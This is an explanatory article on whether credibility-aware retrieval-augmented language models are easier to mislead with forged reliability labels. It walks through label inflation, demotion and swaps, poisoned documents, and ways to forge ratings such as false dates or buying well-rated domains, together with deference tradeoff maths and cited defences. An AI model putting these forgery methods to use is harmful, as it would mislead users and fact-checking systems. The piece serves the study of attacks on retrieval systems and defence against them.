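# Whether credibility-aware language models are easier to mislead with forged reliability labels

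## What are credibility labels, and what does it mean to forge one?

A credibility label is a level, such as "high", "medium" or "low", or a numerical score, that a computer system attaches to a document to indicate how much a language model should rely on it. Developers add these labels to systems that answer questions or check claims using documents from the web or a private collection, because some of those documents are false or out of date. But the labels are separate from the documents' text, so someone who can change them may be able to change the answer without editing the documents. Models built to follow labels may therefore be easier to mislead than models that don't use them.

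### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model learns from a fixed body of text, so it lacks information that the text left out or that appeared later. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies missing information by fetching documents for each question. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three stages. In retrieval, the system searches for documents relevant to the question; for their own dataset, the researchers took the first ten pages that Google returned. In ranking, the system splits the documents into short passages and keeps the most relevant few. In answer generation, the model receives the question with those passages and writes an answer. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) writes the last stage as y = LM([x, D]), where x is the question, D is the set of retrieved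 documents, y is the answer, and the square brackets mean that the system joins the question and documents into one text.

This procedure doesn't check whether a document is true. Many systems rank documents by how similar their content is to the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that a peer-reviewed clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same topic can get similar scores. Pan and colleagues sort the resulting problems into noise (irrelevant documents), outdated information and false information. They add that a model's own knowledge is a poor safeguard against outdated information, because the model learned from old text and the outdated answer may match what it learned. Ge and colleagues give an example in which sources disagree. A search on whether the footballer Paul Pogba quit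 the French national team over remarks by President Macron returns conflicting pages from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency. Some falsehoods are deliberate, as in a poisoned document, which someone writes to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

After retrieving documents and before generating an answer, a system can use credibility labels to discard documents, change their ranking, or give the model each document with its label. Pan and colleagues prefer the last option because labels are imprecise, so filtering would discard useful text along with the bad. In their notation, the final stage is y = LM([x, {[c₁, d₁], [c₂, d₂], …}]), where a label c precedes each document d.

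A credibility-aware model is one that developers have trained, prompted or modified to weigh documents by these labels. Pan and colleagues train models to do this and call the method credibility-aware generation. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts the model's internal workings at run time. A plain model is the same kind of model without such training or modification.

### Where the labels come from

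Many labels start as a judgement about a website, often one made by Media Bias/Fact Check, an online service that rates news outlets. According to its *Methodology*, human reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet, and one primary editor makes the final decision. For factual reporting, they score four things from 0 (best) to 10 (worst): failed fact checks (40% of the total), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). An outlet with scores of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets a weighted total of 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which is rated "Mixed". NewsGuard, a company that also rates news sites, applies nine criteria, and researchers commonly use its ratings with a cut-off. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* counts sites that score below 60 out of 100 as unreliable and the rest as reliable.

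Other people then convert these ratings again. *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a project by the fact-checking organization Science Feedback, merges some two dozen lists into one scale from 0 to 1, on which "Mixed" becomes 0.4. For outlets that the French weekly *Courrier international* describes only in prose, an analyst converted the descriptions into numbers. A remark that the German tabloid *Bild* has more circulation than quality became 0.5.

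Where no rating exists, developers fall back on rules. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) first check a hand-made list of about 150 domains, then Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for about 6,100 more, and then whether the address ends in .gov or .edu. They label the rest "unknown".

Not every label concerns the source. Pan and colleagues combine three ingredients. The search system's relevance score gives a first level R of high, medium or low, which can be counted as 3, 2 and 1. If T is the time between the document's publication and the question, R drops by one level for every full period that T covers, though never below 1. The source has its own level S, and the final label is the lower of the two:

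label = min( max(R − floor(T / period), 1), S )

A highly relevant article from a reputable newspaper starts at 3, but if it was published two and a half periods before the question, it loses two levels and is labelled "low". If the question came a week after publication, the same article might be labelled "high". "Credibility" here therefore combines relevance, age and reputation, whereas Deng and colleagues define it as the probability that a document contains no misinformation.

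A language model can also assign the ratings. Deng and colleagues have one score each document. They also use an "ideal" setting in which they give every true document a 10 and every false one a 1. For outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check does not cover, Ge and colleagues use one model to search for the publisher's record and summarize it, and a second, trained model to convert the summary into a number.

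The model that answers the question usually receives only the finished label. In the input format of Pan and colleagues, a passage begins with "High credibility of text:" followed by the text, and nothing shows which of the three ingredients produced the level. The prompt of Su and colleagues gives the domain name and a "trust" label. Ge and colleagues are a partial exception, since some of their variants pass on the written summary of the outlet's record. Even then, much can be missing. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes cases in which evidence of a source's financial stake in a question is in ownership records or a redirect chain, while the excerpt given to the model contains none of it. A model with only this input can compare a label with the text beside it and with the other documents, but it can't check how the label was produced.

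### Five documents about a bridge

An invented example helps distinguish the different kinds of wrong label. Somebody asks what year a bridge opened, and the system retrieves five documents. Documents 1 to 4 (from a city archive, a newspaper, an engineering society and a small museum) correctly give 1931. Document 5, a poisoned blog post, gives 1938. The four-to-one ratio follows a set-up that Deng and colleagues use. With correct labels, the first four documents are marked "high" credibility and the blog post is marked "low".

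| Case | Documents 1–3 (1931) | Document 4 (1931) | Document 5 (1938, poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | high | high | low |
| Accidental error | high | low | low |
| Inflation | high | high | high |
| Demotion | low | low | low |
| Swap | low | low | high |
| Removal | unknown | unknown | unknown |

In the second row, the rater made an honest mistake about the museum. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) documents how the language model Llama 3.3 rated unfamiliar websites. The model mislabelled migrationcenter.co.uk, a low-credibility site, after assuming from the name that the site dealt with visas and immigration. It correctly rated another low-credibility site "low", but only because it knew nothing about the site. People also make mistakes. Ge and colleagues found that their annotators thought most of the misleading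 sources that Media Bias/Fact Check flags as unreliable were trustworthy.

Labels also become outdated. A change of ownership can prompt a new review, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but the old rating stands until someone carries out that review. The site also covers only a small part of what a search engine can return, with 9,850 active sources according to its *About This Data*.

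A subtler error comes from applying a label for a whole website to a single page. Science Feedback's database of links to misinformation contains more than 100 from the BBC, partly because the BBC publishes so much and partly because its guests say what they like. A "high" label may therefore be fair for the BBC but wrong for a particular page. The problem is worse for social media. Science Feedback leaves these platforms out of its link-based scores because it considers one score for so many different authors meaningless, while the hand-made list of Su and colleagues labels social media "low". *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) reports that different raters of news domains largely agree, but this does not show that a domain's label is right for each of its pages.

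The other rows of the table show what a forger can do. Inflation raises the label of a false document, and demotion lowers the label of a true one. Because the scale ends at "high", inflation alone can only give the blog post the same label as the other four documents. The labels then no longer distinguish the documents, and four of the five still contradict the blog post. Demoting all four true documents also makes the labels equal. A label swap combines inflation and demotion, and it is the only row in which the labels favour 1938.

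Su and colleagues define the swap as exchanging "high" and "low" labels while leaving "medium" and "unknown" labels, texts and source names unchanged. Its effect depends on the original labels. If all five documents were true and labelled "high", a swap would lower every rating and favour no document. Removal replaces every label with "unknown", which adds no false ratings but takes away information the model might have needed.

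Accidental errors and forgery can produce identical labels. An adversary who lowered only the museum's label, for example, would produce the second row of the table. The difference appears over many questions, because accidental errors occur wherever the rating method is weak, on both true and false documents, while an adversary can choose the labels that matter most to the answer.

### The assumed adversary

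The attacker assumed here can change the labels of retrieved documents and may also have written one of the documents, but cannot change the model, the search system or the text of the other documents. Su and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the labels but not the text of any document.

Much other work on attacks against RAG concerns the text of sources. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, studies an adversary who edits passages after retrieval. *CiteShade* (2026) studies an attacker who controls exactly one source and can put almost anything in it. This attacker needs little access, such as the ability to maintain a web page or upload a file to a shared collection, and *CiteShade* notes that the same access also allows attacks on metadata alone.

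The most direct way to forge a credibility label is to alter it where the system stores it. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025), for instance, describes a fact-checking system that stores a credibility rating with each extracted passage, along with the web address and time of extraction. An attacker can also exploit how labels are assigned. If the rating depends on the publication date, a false date may be enough. If a language model rates the document, the document can include text written to win a higher rating. If ratings apply to whole domains, an attacker can buy a well-rated site and publish there until the next review.

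The difficulty of forging a label also depends on how its ingredients are combined. Pan and colleagues rate a document "high" only if its relevance, date and source all rate high, so a forger must get all three right to inflate a label but can demote a document by spoiling just one. Relevance is easy to inflate because a poisoned document is written to match the question. For that reason, *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a layered defence for RAG, gives relevance the smallest weight in its trust score. It gives the largest weight to the source's label, on the stated condition that the label is correct.

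Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed value for its type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Relabeling an AI-generated document as peer-reviewed therefore more than triples its score, whatever the text contains. The researchers acknowledge that an adversary who knows the system could give misleading content a high-reliability label and escape the penalty.

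### What an experiment can measure

Experiments on labels measure three different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

Sensitivity is the weakest. A model is sensitive to labels if changing only the labels changes anything in its output. In the bridge example, a model might answer "1931" both times, but with a stated confidence of 0.9 under correct labels and 0.6 after a swap. That model is sensitive to the labels, even though its answer is still correct.

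An answer change is a stronger event, in which the same documents with different labels lead to a different answer. The flip rate is the share of answers that change in this way. In TRUSTSWAP, the label-changing test of Su and colleagues, it counts only pairs of answers in which the model stated a confidence of at least 0.7 before or after the change. For each claim in the test, the model answers "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". A reversal is a change between the first two answers, and an abstention flip is a change to or from the third. The flip rate ignores the direction of a change, so it counts a change from 1931 to 1938, a change from 1938 to 1931, and a change to no answer.

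To find out whether credibility-aware models are easier to mislead, a researcher has to count wrong answers and compare them with those of a plain model on the same documents:

extra harm = (share of poisoned answers, credibility-aware model with forged labels) − (share of poisoned answers, plain model)

A positive number means that forged labels leave the credibility-aware model worse off than a plain model, one that was never built to follow labels. Sensitivity and flip rate can't show this, because neither takes the plain model's results into account. Suppose, with invented figures, that a credibility-aware model answers 100 questions like the one about the bridge. With correct labels, it gives the poisoned answer 5 times. After the labels are swapped, it gives the poisoned answer 25 times, including the original 5, and its other answers stay the same. The flip rate is 20%, however the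 plain model performs. If the plain model gives the poisoned answer 30 times, the credibility-aware model is still safer, even with every label forged, but if the plain model gives it only 15 times, the credibility-aware model is worse.

The result can also depend on the plain model chosen for comparison. A plain model that receives no labels shows what a developer would get by leaving labels out of the system. One that receives the same forged labels in its prompt shows what the training or modification adds, since even a model not trained to use labels may react to the word "high" in front of a text.

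The two models should also be built on the same language model and receive exactly the same documents, which can be hard to guarantee. Fasolino had to replace earlier measurements after discovering that a programming error had put one corrupted passage into the condition published as the clean baseline. A similar mistake in the plain model's input would raise its error count and make the credibility-aware model look safer than it is.

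## Why might following labels make a model easier to mislead?

Labels give an attacker a second way to change the answer, besides the text of the documents. The argument that this makes a credibility-aware model easier to mislead than a plain one has four premises:

1. Labels influence the answer.
2. Many answers depend on one source of labels.
3. Changing a label costs less than writing persuasive false text.
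4. The model doesn't check the label against the content of the documents.

If all four are true, someone who gains access to one list of ratings can change the model's answers to many questions without writing any text.

Two papers have made parts of this argument. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge the risk of forged labels and conclude that a system like theirs also needs a signal taken from the content. They note that documents with falsely raised labels are harder to suppress, and leave a more rigorous test of such labels to future work. Su and colleagues propose that the content alone should decide the verdict, while the labels affect only the model's confidence and whether it looks for more evidence. They accept that a looser rule can be reasonable, such as giving no verdict when all the sources are poor, but argue that a system needs the strict rule if an attacker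 can manipulate its labels. Neither paper compares a model that follows forged labels with one that never had labels, so neither shows that following forged labels leaves a system worse off.

### If one of the premises is false

If labels don't influence a model's answer, forging them can't change it, but adding them can't make it more accurate either. Su and colleagues propose a rule that would have this effect on verdicts, although a forged label could still lower the model's confidence or prompt an unnecessary search. The models they tested did not follow the rule. Changing the labels altered between about 4% and 50% of confident verdicts, depending on the model and the data.

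Many systems get their labels from a single source. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), for example, one language model gives every document a credibility score from 0 to 10, so a fault in that model can affect every answer. If a system combined several independent ratings, an attacker would have to corrupt most of them.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates each source's reliability from its answers instead of using a rating list. The system puts the same test questions to each source separately and takes a vote on the answer to each question. It then rates each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, and repeats the vote with the new ratings as weights until the ratings settle. A source can't get a high rating by editing a list, because its answers have to agree with those of other sources.

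But the system then stores the ratings and uses them for every later question, so a single changed rating can decide an answer. In one of the researchers' examples, six sources are asked when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* returns. Three have no answer. Two, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, give November 2018, and one, with 0.89, gives the correct date, November 2017. The system multiplies each reliability by the number of sources, subtracts 1, and adds up the results for each date. The wrong date gets 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and the correct one gets 4.34. If an attacker changed the stored 0.89 to 0.26, the correct date would get only 0.56 and lose.

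A simple majority vote also gives November 2018, so this forgery would only take away the benefit of the ratings. To make the system do worse than a majority vote, the attacker would need a question that most sources answer correctly and would have to change the ratings enough for the minority's wrong answer to win.

Whether forging labels takes less effort than planting false text is harder to judge. One change to a website's rating affects every page from that site and every question that retrieves one, whereas false text has to fit the question. *ReliableRAG* used three false documents per question in its tests, but a language model wrote them, so producing false text also takes little effort. The parts of the system that the attacker can reach matter more. Fasolino considers attackers who control a cache between the search system and the model, edit the document store, or interfere with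 the step that formats passages. These attackers can rewrite the text directly and may not need to change the labels. Forging labels makes most sense when they are stored separately from the text and are less well protected.

But if labels are harder to change than texts, following labels makes a model harder to mislead. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) take this position in *ReliabilityRAG* for web search, where a page's rank can serve as a sign of its reliability.

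The last premise fails if the model can detect when a label doesn't fit the content. A forged label would then work only where the documents gave no reason to doubt it. How much this helps depends on how many forged labels the model detects.

### The tradeoff in numbers

Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that its labels, taken together, point to one of them. A plain model, which is given no labels, is right with probability q. A deferential model follows the labels with probability d and otherwise judges the content as well as the plain model does. An attacker has inverted the labels on a fraction f of the questions, so that they point to the wrong answer.

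The deferential model can be right in two ways. It can follow labels that are correct, which has probability d(1 − f), or it can set the labels aside and judge the content correctly, which has probability (1 − d)q. Its accuracy is the sum:

accuracy = d(1 − f) + (1 − d)q

Subtracting q, the accuracy of the plain model, gives the benefit of deference:

benefit = d(1 − f − q)

This is positive only when f is below 1 − q, and it falls by d for each unit increase in f. The break-even point doesn't depend on d, so a model that defers more gains more below that point and loses more above it.

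As an invented example, let q = 0.6 and d = 0.8. With correct labels, the deferential model has an accuracy of 0.80 + 0.12 = 0.92, compared with 0.60 for the plain model. Each additional 10% of labels inverted lowers the deferential model's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Both models score 0.60 when 40% of labels are inverted, and the deferential model scores 0.12 when all are inverted.

The break-even point also depends on how accurate the plain model is. If it were right 90% of the time, deferring to the labels would stop helping once more than 10% of them were inverted. The better the plain model reads the evidence, the smaller the share of bad labels at which deference stops helping.

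A developer can limit the damage by choosing a smaller d, but this also reduces the benefit of correct labels. Accuracy with every label correct is always d higher than accuracy with every label inverted. To guarantee an accuracy of at least 0.45 even with every label inverted, d can't be higher than 0.25, and accuracy with correct labels is then only 0.70. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's system has a comparable setting, the spread between its highest and lowest source values. On four test questions, a narrow spread raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 0.50 to 0.55, while a wider one raised it to 0.80. But a narrow spread would also limit how far a forged label could move a document.

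The formula simplifies in several ways:

- It treats labels as either correct or fully inverted. Many forgeries are weaker than that. In the bridge example, raising the blog post's label only made all five labels equal.
- It assumes that following correct labels always gives the right answer, although a reputable source can be wrong. If correct labels lead to the right answer only 90% of the time, the break-even point in the example falls from 0.40 to about 0.33.
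- It assumes that learning to follow labels doesn't make the model any worse at reading the documents.
- It keeps d the same whether or not the labels are plausible, which is the premise that the model makes no check.

The last assumption matters most. Suppose the model recognizes and ignores half of the inverted labels, without rejecting any correct ones. It still scores 0.92 with correct labels, but with every label inverted it now scores 0.36 instead of 0.12. That is a large improvement, but still well below the plain model's 0.60. In this calculation, the deferential system would have to catch every inverted label to match that score.

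### A small average loss can hide a large targeted one

An attacker can limit forged labels to the few questions they care about and has no reason to invert labels at random. Shen and colleagues give the example of someone who wants their own product to appear in the answer when people ask for the best-selling sedan in the United States.

Suppose the attacker inverts the labels on 2% of questions. The deferential model's average accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.904, still far above the plain model's 0.60, but its accuracy on the targeted questions is 0.12. Out of 1,000 questions, 20 are targeted, and the deferential model gets two or three of those right, while the plain model would get 12.

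A developer who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss this, because the attack lowers the average by only 1.6 percentage points, and chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 points in a test of 400 questions. Comparing the average share of inverted labels (2%) with the break-even point (40%) would also be misleading, because the share is 100% for a person asking a targeted question.

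### How much weight a label deserves

The probability d is a crude description of deference, because a sensible model would rely on labels more when the content is unclear. Bayesian reasoning, which weighs each piece of evidence by its reliability, gives a more careful version of the argument.

If a label is wrong with probability e, it deserves the weight

weight = ln((1 − e) / e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A label believed to be wrong 10% of the time is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so its weight is ln 9 = 2.20. Content can be put on the same scale. If the documents alone make one answer 80% likely, the odds are four to one and the weight is ln 4 = 1.39. If neither answer was more likely beforehand, and the label and the content err independently, the weights can be added when they agree and subtracted when they conflict.

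In this example, when the label and the content conflict, the label outweighs the content by 0.81, so the label's answer is about 69% likely. A model that reasons perfectly from these beliefs will therefore override content that is 80% convincing. If the label is forged, the model gives the wrong answer despite reasoning correctly. The label outweighs the content whenever e is below 1 minus the probability that the content gives to its own answer, which is the same break-even condition as before.

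Telling the model that forgery exists doesn't help much. Suppose labels are wrong by accident 10% of the time, and an attacker also makes the labels wrong on 2% of questions. The overall error rate is then 11.8%, and the label's correct weight is 2.01, still more than the content's 1.39. The content would outweigh the label only if the model assigned more than a 20% chance to the label on this particular question being wrong. With accidental errors still at 10%, that means assigning forgery a probability above about 11%. An attacker who forges labels rarely, and leaves no sign of which ones, can stay below that level.

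Several labels can mislead a model more than one label would. Five independent labels that agree, each with a 10% error rate, would justify odds of 59,049 to 1. If all five come from one list that an attacker has edited, they deserve no more weight than one label. A model that adds their weights as if they were independent will be almost certain of a false answer.

A document's reliability label may not be independent of its content. When a language model scores a document by reading it, as in *ReliableRAG*, the same persuasive false text can get a high score and mislead the model that writes the answer.

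### The same tradeoff in the theory of algorithms

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with programs that receive predictions that may be wrong. In *Algorithms with Predictions*, Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) call a program consistent if it does nearly as well as possible when the prediction is right, and robust if, when the prediction is wrong, it does no worse than a program without predictions.

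In some problems, a program can get most of the benefit of a good guess and most of the protection against a bad one. One example is searching a sorted list from a guessed position, as a customer might look for Agatha Christie near the start of a shelf arranged by author. The customer can check the guess at once against the shelf itself, because the first book they pick up shows whether to go left or right. A bad guess therefore adds only a few steps.

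Other problems offer no such check. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for a fixed price, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a prediction, she can limit her spending to about twice the ideal amount by renting until she has paid the purchase price and then buying. If she relies completely on a prediction of a short season and the season is long, her costs have no limit. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii describe a compromise with a setting λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more reliance on the prediction. She spends at most 1 + λ times the ideal amount if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong. With λ = 0.5, the limits are 1.5 and 3, and with λ = 0.2 they are 1.2 and 6. A model that receives only a finished label is more like the skier than the customer in the bookshop, because it has little to check the label against.

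Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, derive the same expressions as the accuracy formula. They study someone who receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each one immediately. They measure success as a share of the value that a person with perfect foresight would get. One strategy follows the predictions with probability p and otherwise uses a method that guarantees a share c without them. It gets at least p + (1 − p)c when the predictions are right and at least (1 − p)c when an adversary chooses them. Replacing p with d and c with q gives the deferential model's accuracy with correct labels and with inverted labels, respectively.

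They also prove that if the predictions can be wrong in any way, the guaranteed shares for right and wrong predictions can't add up to more than 1. This limit is less strict if the program receives a single prediction of the best offer and that prediction is never too high. The program can then guarantee the usual one half in the worst case and three quarters when the prediction is accurate. For labels, this suggests that restricting how an attacker can change them, such as by making them hard to raise, might protect a model better than having it rely on them less.

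That is only an analogy. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of this field, that none of its guarantees apply to a language model's predictions without a new mathematical model and proof. The survey describes one assumption that resembles the fraction f, in which each prediction is correct with at least a set probability and can otherwise be anything. That assumption also requires errors to be independent, so a real attacker who chooses the questions breaks it.

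### The reply that plain models can be misled by text

The comparison so far has favored the plain model, because the attacker changed only labels, which the plain model doesn't see. Attackers can also change the documents' text. The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes models that make false claims with more confidence because a misleading document looks authoritative, and lists an authoritative writing style among the causes. A document's wording can therefore make it seem reliable even without a label.

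Suppose poisoned text lowers q from 0.6 to 0.3. The table gives each model's accuracy, again with d = 0.8 and invented figures.

| What the attacker changes | Plain model | Deferential model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Texts only | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Labels only | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Texts and labels | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Labels protect a model well against an attacker who can change only the texts. Poisoning the texts also raises the break-even point from 40% to 70% inverted labels, because it makes the plain model less accurate. But an attacker who can change either the texts or the labels will choose whichever attack works better. The plain model is most vulnerable to poisoned texts, which reduce its accuracy to 0.30, while the deferential model is most vulnerable to forged labels, which reduce its accuracy to 0.12. Whether labels are worth using therefore depends on whether attackers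 can change them.

Shen and colleagues argue that attackers mostly can't forge reliability signals in web search. A page benefits from its rank only if it ranks highly, and search engine companies have spent more than two decades building defences against manipulation. An attacker would have to beat those defences and then get past a filter that compares the documents with one another.

Their experiments support the claim that plain systems are fragile. In one test, they put a malicious document containing instructions to the model among ten search results. A plain system using Mistral-7B fell from 64% correct to 49% when the malicious document came first and to 12% when it came last.

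The experiments also show what happens when a malicious document has a good rank, which is comparable to inflating its label. For lists of 50 documents, their system draws 20 small samples and picks highly ranked documents more often. The first document gets about 10% of the draws and the last about 0.06%. The system answers the question from each sample, finds the largest group of answers that don't contradict one another, and uses the documents behind them for the final answer. The researchers measured how often the malicious document was among those documents, and how often the final answer was correct, using Mistral-7B:

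| Rank of the malicious document | Selected for the final answer | Accuracy with rank-based sampling | Accuracy of the plain system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 55.2% | 38.8% |
| 25 | 12.3% | 69.0% | 21.2% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 71.8% | 9.2% |

A high rank made the malicious document far more likely to get through, as the single-lever argument predicts. But the system that used ranks did better than the plain one even when the malicious document ranked first, probably because it also checks whether the documents agree, so rank alone doesn't decide the answer. When Shen and colleagues gave the top document a smaller share of the draws, the system became slightly more robust to a malicious top document and slightly less robust to a malicious lower one, which is the tradeoff d describes.

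These results are the strongest published answer to the argument, but they cover a limited kind of attack. In this test, one document out of 50 was malicious and the other 49 kept their proper ranks. Someone who could edit the ranking could demote all the good documents at once. Shen and colleagues exclude attacks on the search provider's own systems, where such an edit would happen. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their system. If someone hacks a reliable source's account and publishes falsehoods there, the source keeps its high rating until the next update.

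## How does a label change the answer in each kind of system?

Two systems can follow labels equally often and still respond differently to a forged one, because a label can act at different points between the search and the answer. It can appear in the prompt as ordinary text, change how much attention the model gives to a document, or determine whether the model receives the document. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, can also change how much weight the model gives to a label in the prompt. The later a forged label acts, the more of the original evidence the model still has.

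### Labels written into the prompt

The simplest design needs no training. The developer writes a label beside each document and adds an instruction on how to use it. Deng and colleagues compare their own method with a prompt of this kind. In the prompt, they tell the model that every passage has a truthfulness score from 0 to 10, that a higher score means greater credibility, and that the answer should combine "multiple passages and their credibility". The prompt has no instructions for weighing a score against the text, or for handling a highly scored passage that contradicts four others.

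The model processes a label in the prompt as ordinary input text, and no formula reduces a document's influence by a fixed amount for a score of 3. The effect of a forged label therefore depends on what the model has learned about words like "credibility", on the wording of the prompt and on the other documents. The model also receives the full text of every document, so it can disregard a label if it detects a mismatch with the content.

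Changing one label can still reverse a verdict. In an example from Su and colleagues, the model checks the claim that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. It receives three pieces of evidence: an archived web page reporting that the church would admit only 240 people because of social distancing, a Facebook page mentioning that the senior pastor referred to social distancing, and a photo agency's page that adds almost nothing. The Facebook page is labelled "low" and the other two "unknown". The model's output is "supports", with a confidence of 0.95. When the researchers change only the "low" label to "high", the output becomes "refutes", again with a confidence of 0.95. Chance can't explain the difference, because the model always outputs the most probable next word, and the reversal occurred in all five training runs.

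Raising the label happened to produce the correct verdict, since the claim is false. But if the Facebook page had started with "high", an attacker could have made the verdict wrong by changing the label to "low", and the model's stated confidence would not have revealed the error. This single example shows that one label can reverse a verdict, but it was chosen for illustration and doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers had fine-tuned the model for fact-checking without rewarding it for following labels.

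### Fine-tuning a model to use labels

Pan and colleagues developed credibility-aware generation (CAG) because they found that existing models made little use of labels in a prompt. The input looks much the same, with a prefix such as "High credibility of text:" in front of each passage, but the model has been trained on thousands of examples of how to answer from passages labelled this way.

The researchers made these examples from existing collections of questions, answers and documents. They used a search program to score how well each document matched the question, then grouped the scores into high, medium and low levels. They did the same for individual sentences so that the model would learn to handle labels on both short and long pieces of text. They used levels instead of exact scores because levels are easier for a model to learn and a small scoring error often leaves the level unchanged.

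They then needed answers that used the labels, so they gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and asked it to explain the answer using both the documents' content and their credibility. Because GPT-3.5 already had the answer, it didn't have to work out which documents to believe. These explanations replaced the short answers in the original data, giving about 15,000 training examples.

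The last step was to fine-tune a language model to reproduce the explanations one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The training loss, which measures the model's error, is

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | question, labelled documents, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the explanation and p is the probability that the model gives it after seeing the input and the tokens before it. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the model to make the total smaller.

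Nothing in this formula mentions credibility. The model learns to use labels because they help it predict the explanation, and they do so because "high" usually marks the text that contains the answer. Any regular link between labels and answers can have this effect. In the data that Su and colleagues used for training, for example, every claim with a low-trust source had the verdict "refutes", so a model could predict those verdicts without reading the evidence. (They also tried training on swapped labels to break such links.)

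The formula also has no term for whether a label is true. The search program sometimes gives a low level to a document that contains the answer. Because the explanation must still reach that answer, training probably includes some cases in which the model should disregard a label. But these cases arise by accident from relevance scoring, and no step in the training procedure deliberately gives a false document a high label.

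Pan and colleagues trained their models on labels that reflected only relevance, but they report that the models also made good use of labels based on publication date and source reliability. They treat this flexibility as an advantage. In their case studies, "high" can mark documents that match a user's search history, or a company's private records when these conflict with public ones. The label therefore works as a general instruction to prefer a document, whatever the reason.

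Forging one label in CAG means changing one word of the prompt, as in the untrained design, but the model has learned to give that word more weight. No formula predicts the effect, so only an experiment can measure it. The model has also learned to give credibility as a reason for its answers, so its explanation may repeat the forged label to the user, describing the source document as highly credible.

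### How the CAG benchmark combines its ratings

To test their models, Pan and colleagues built a benchmark with the label rule given earlier. A document's relevance level R, minus one for each full period since publication but never below 1, gives its rt_score. The label is the lower of that and the source's rating S:

Cred = min(rt_score, S)

Taking the minimum makes low labels easy to produce. Of the nine combinations of rt_score and S, five give "low", three give "medium" and only one gives "high". The table shows what happens to a true article and a poisoned one when a forger changes a single component.

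| Document | R | Full periods since publication | rt_score | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True article, correct data | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | high |
| True article, false date | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | low |
| True article, source rating lowered | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | low |
| Poisoned article, correct data | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | low |
| Poisoned article, source rating raised | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | high |
| Older poisoned article, source rating raised | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | medium |

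A poisoned article usually scores high on two of the three components already, because it matches the question and its author can publish it the same day. Only the source rating keeps its label low, so raising that rating alone changes the label from "low" to "high". Taking the minimum of the components protects against inflated labels only if the forger has trouble raising more than one of them.

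The benchmark's own false news is in this position. Language models wrote it for each question, and the researchers gave it a low source rating because they knew it was false. One example asks which Republican candidate had just left the 2024 presidential race. Three of the four passages are invented stories about Nikki Haley, two claiming that she withdrew and one denying it, and all three are labeled "low". The only real report is labeled "high" and describes a former vice president (Mike Pence) suspending his campaign. If a forger lowers the rating of the real report's source, all four passages are labeled "low", and the labels no longer separate the real report from the invented ones. In the bridge example, four true documents would still have contradicted the blog post, but here there is only one true passage among three false ones.

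A forger can also exploit the way the system scores an article's age. The score depends on how long news is expected to stay current, which varies with the question. A language model chooses this period from five options between one week and six months, and the system takes a vote over three attempts. For a highly relevant article that is 40 days old, a period of six months gives an rt_score of 3, one month gives 2 and one week gives 1. A mistake or interference in choosing the period can change the score of every document retrieved for the question.

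### Changing the model's attention

CrAM, the method of Deng and colleagues, changes a calculation inside the model while it runs, without fine-tuning the model or putting labels in the prompt. At each token, a language model calculates how much weight to give each of the tokens it has read so far. These weights are called attention and add up to 1. Many units, called attention heads, do this calculation in parallel. Each head has its own learned parameters and tends to pick up different patterns. Llama3-8B, one of the models in the study, has 1,024 heads.

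CrAM modifies only the heads that have most to do with repeating false information. To find them, the researchers assemble a question, several true documents and one false document that supports a particular wrong answer. They then test each head as follows:

1. They record P₀, the probability that the unmodified model gives the wrong answer.
2. They make one head ignore the false document and record the new probability, P₁.
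3. They subtract P₁ from P₀ to get the head's contribution to the wrong answer.

If the probability of the wrong answer falls from 0.60 to 0.57, for instance, the head's contribution is 0.03. The researchers average each head's contribution over 100 questions and rank the heads. Most contributions are close to zero. The researchers then use a separate set of 100 questions to choose how many of the top-ranked heads to modify. Modifying every head gives worse answers than modifying a selection.

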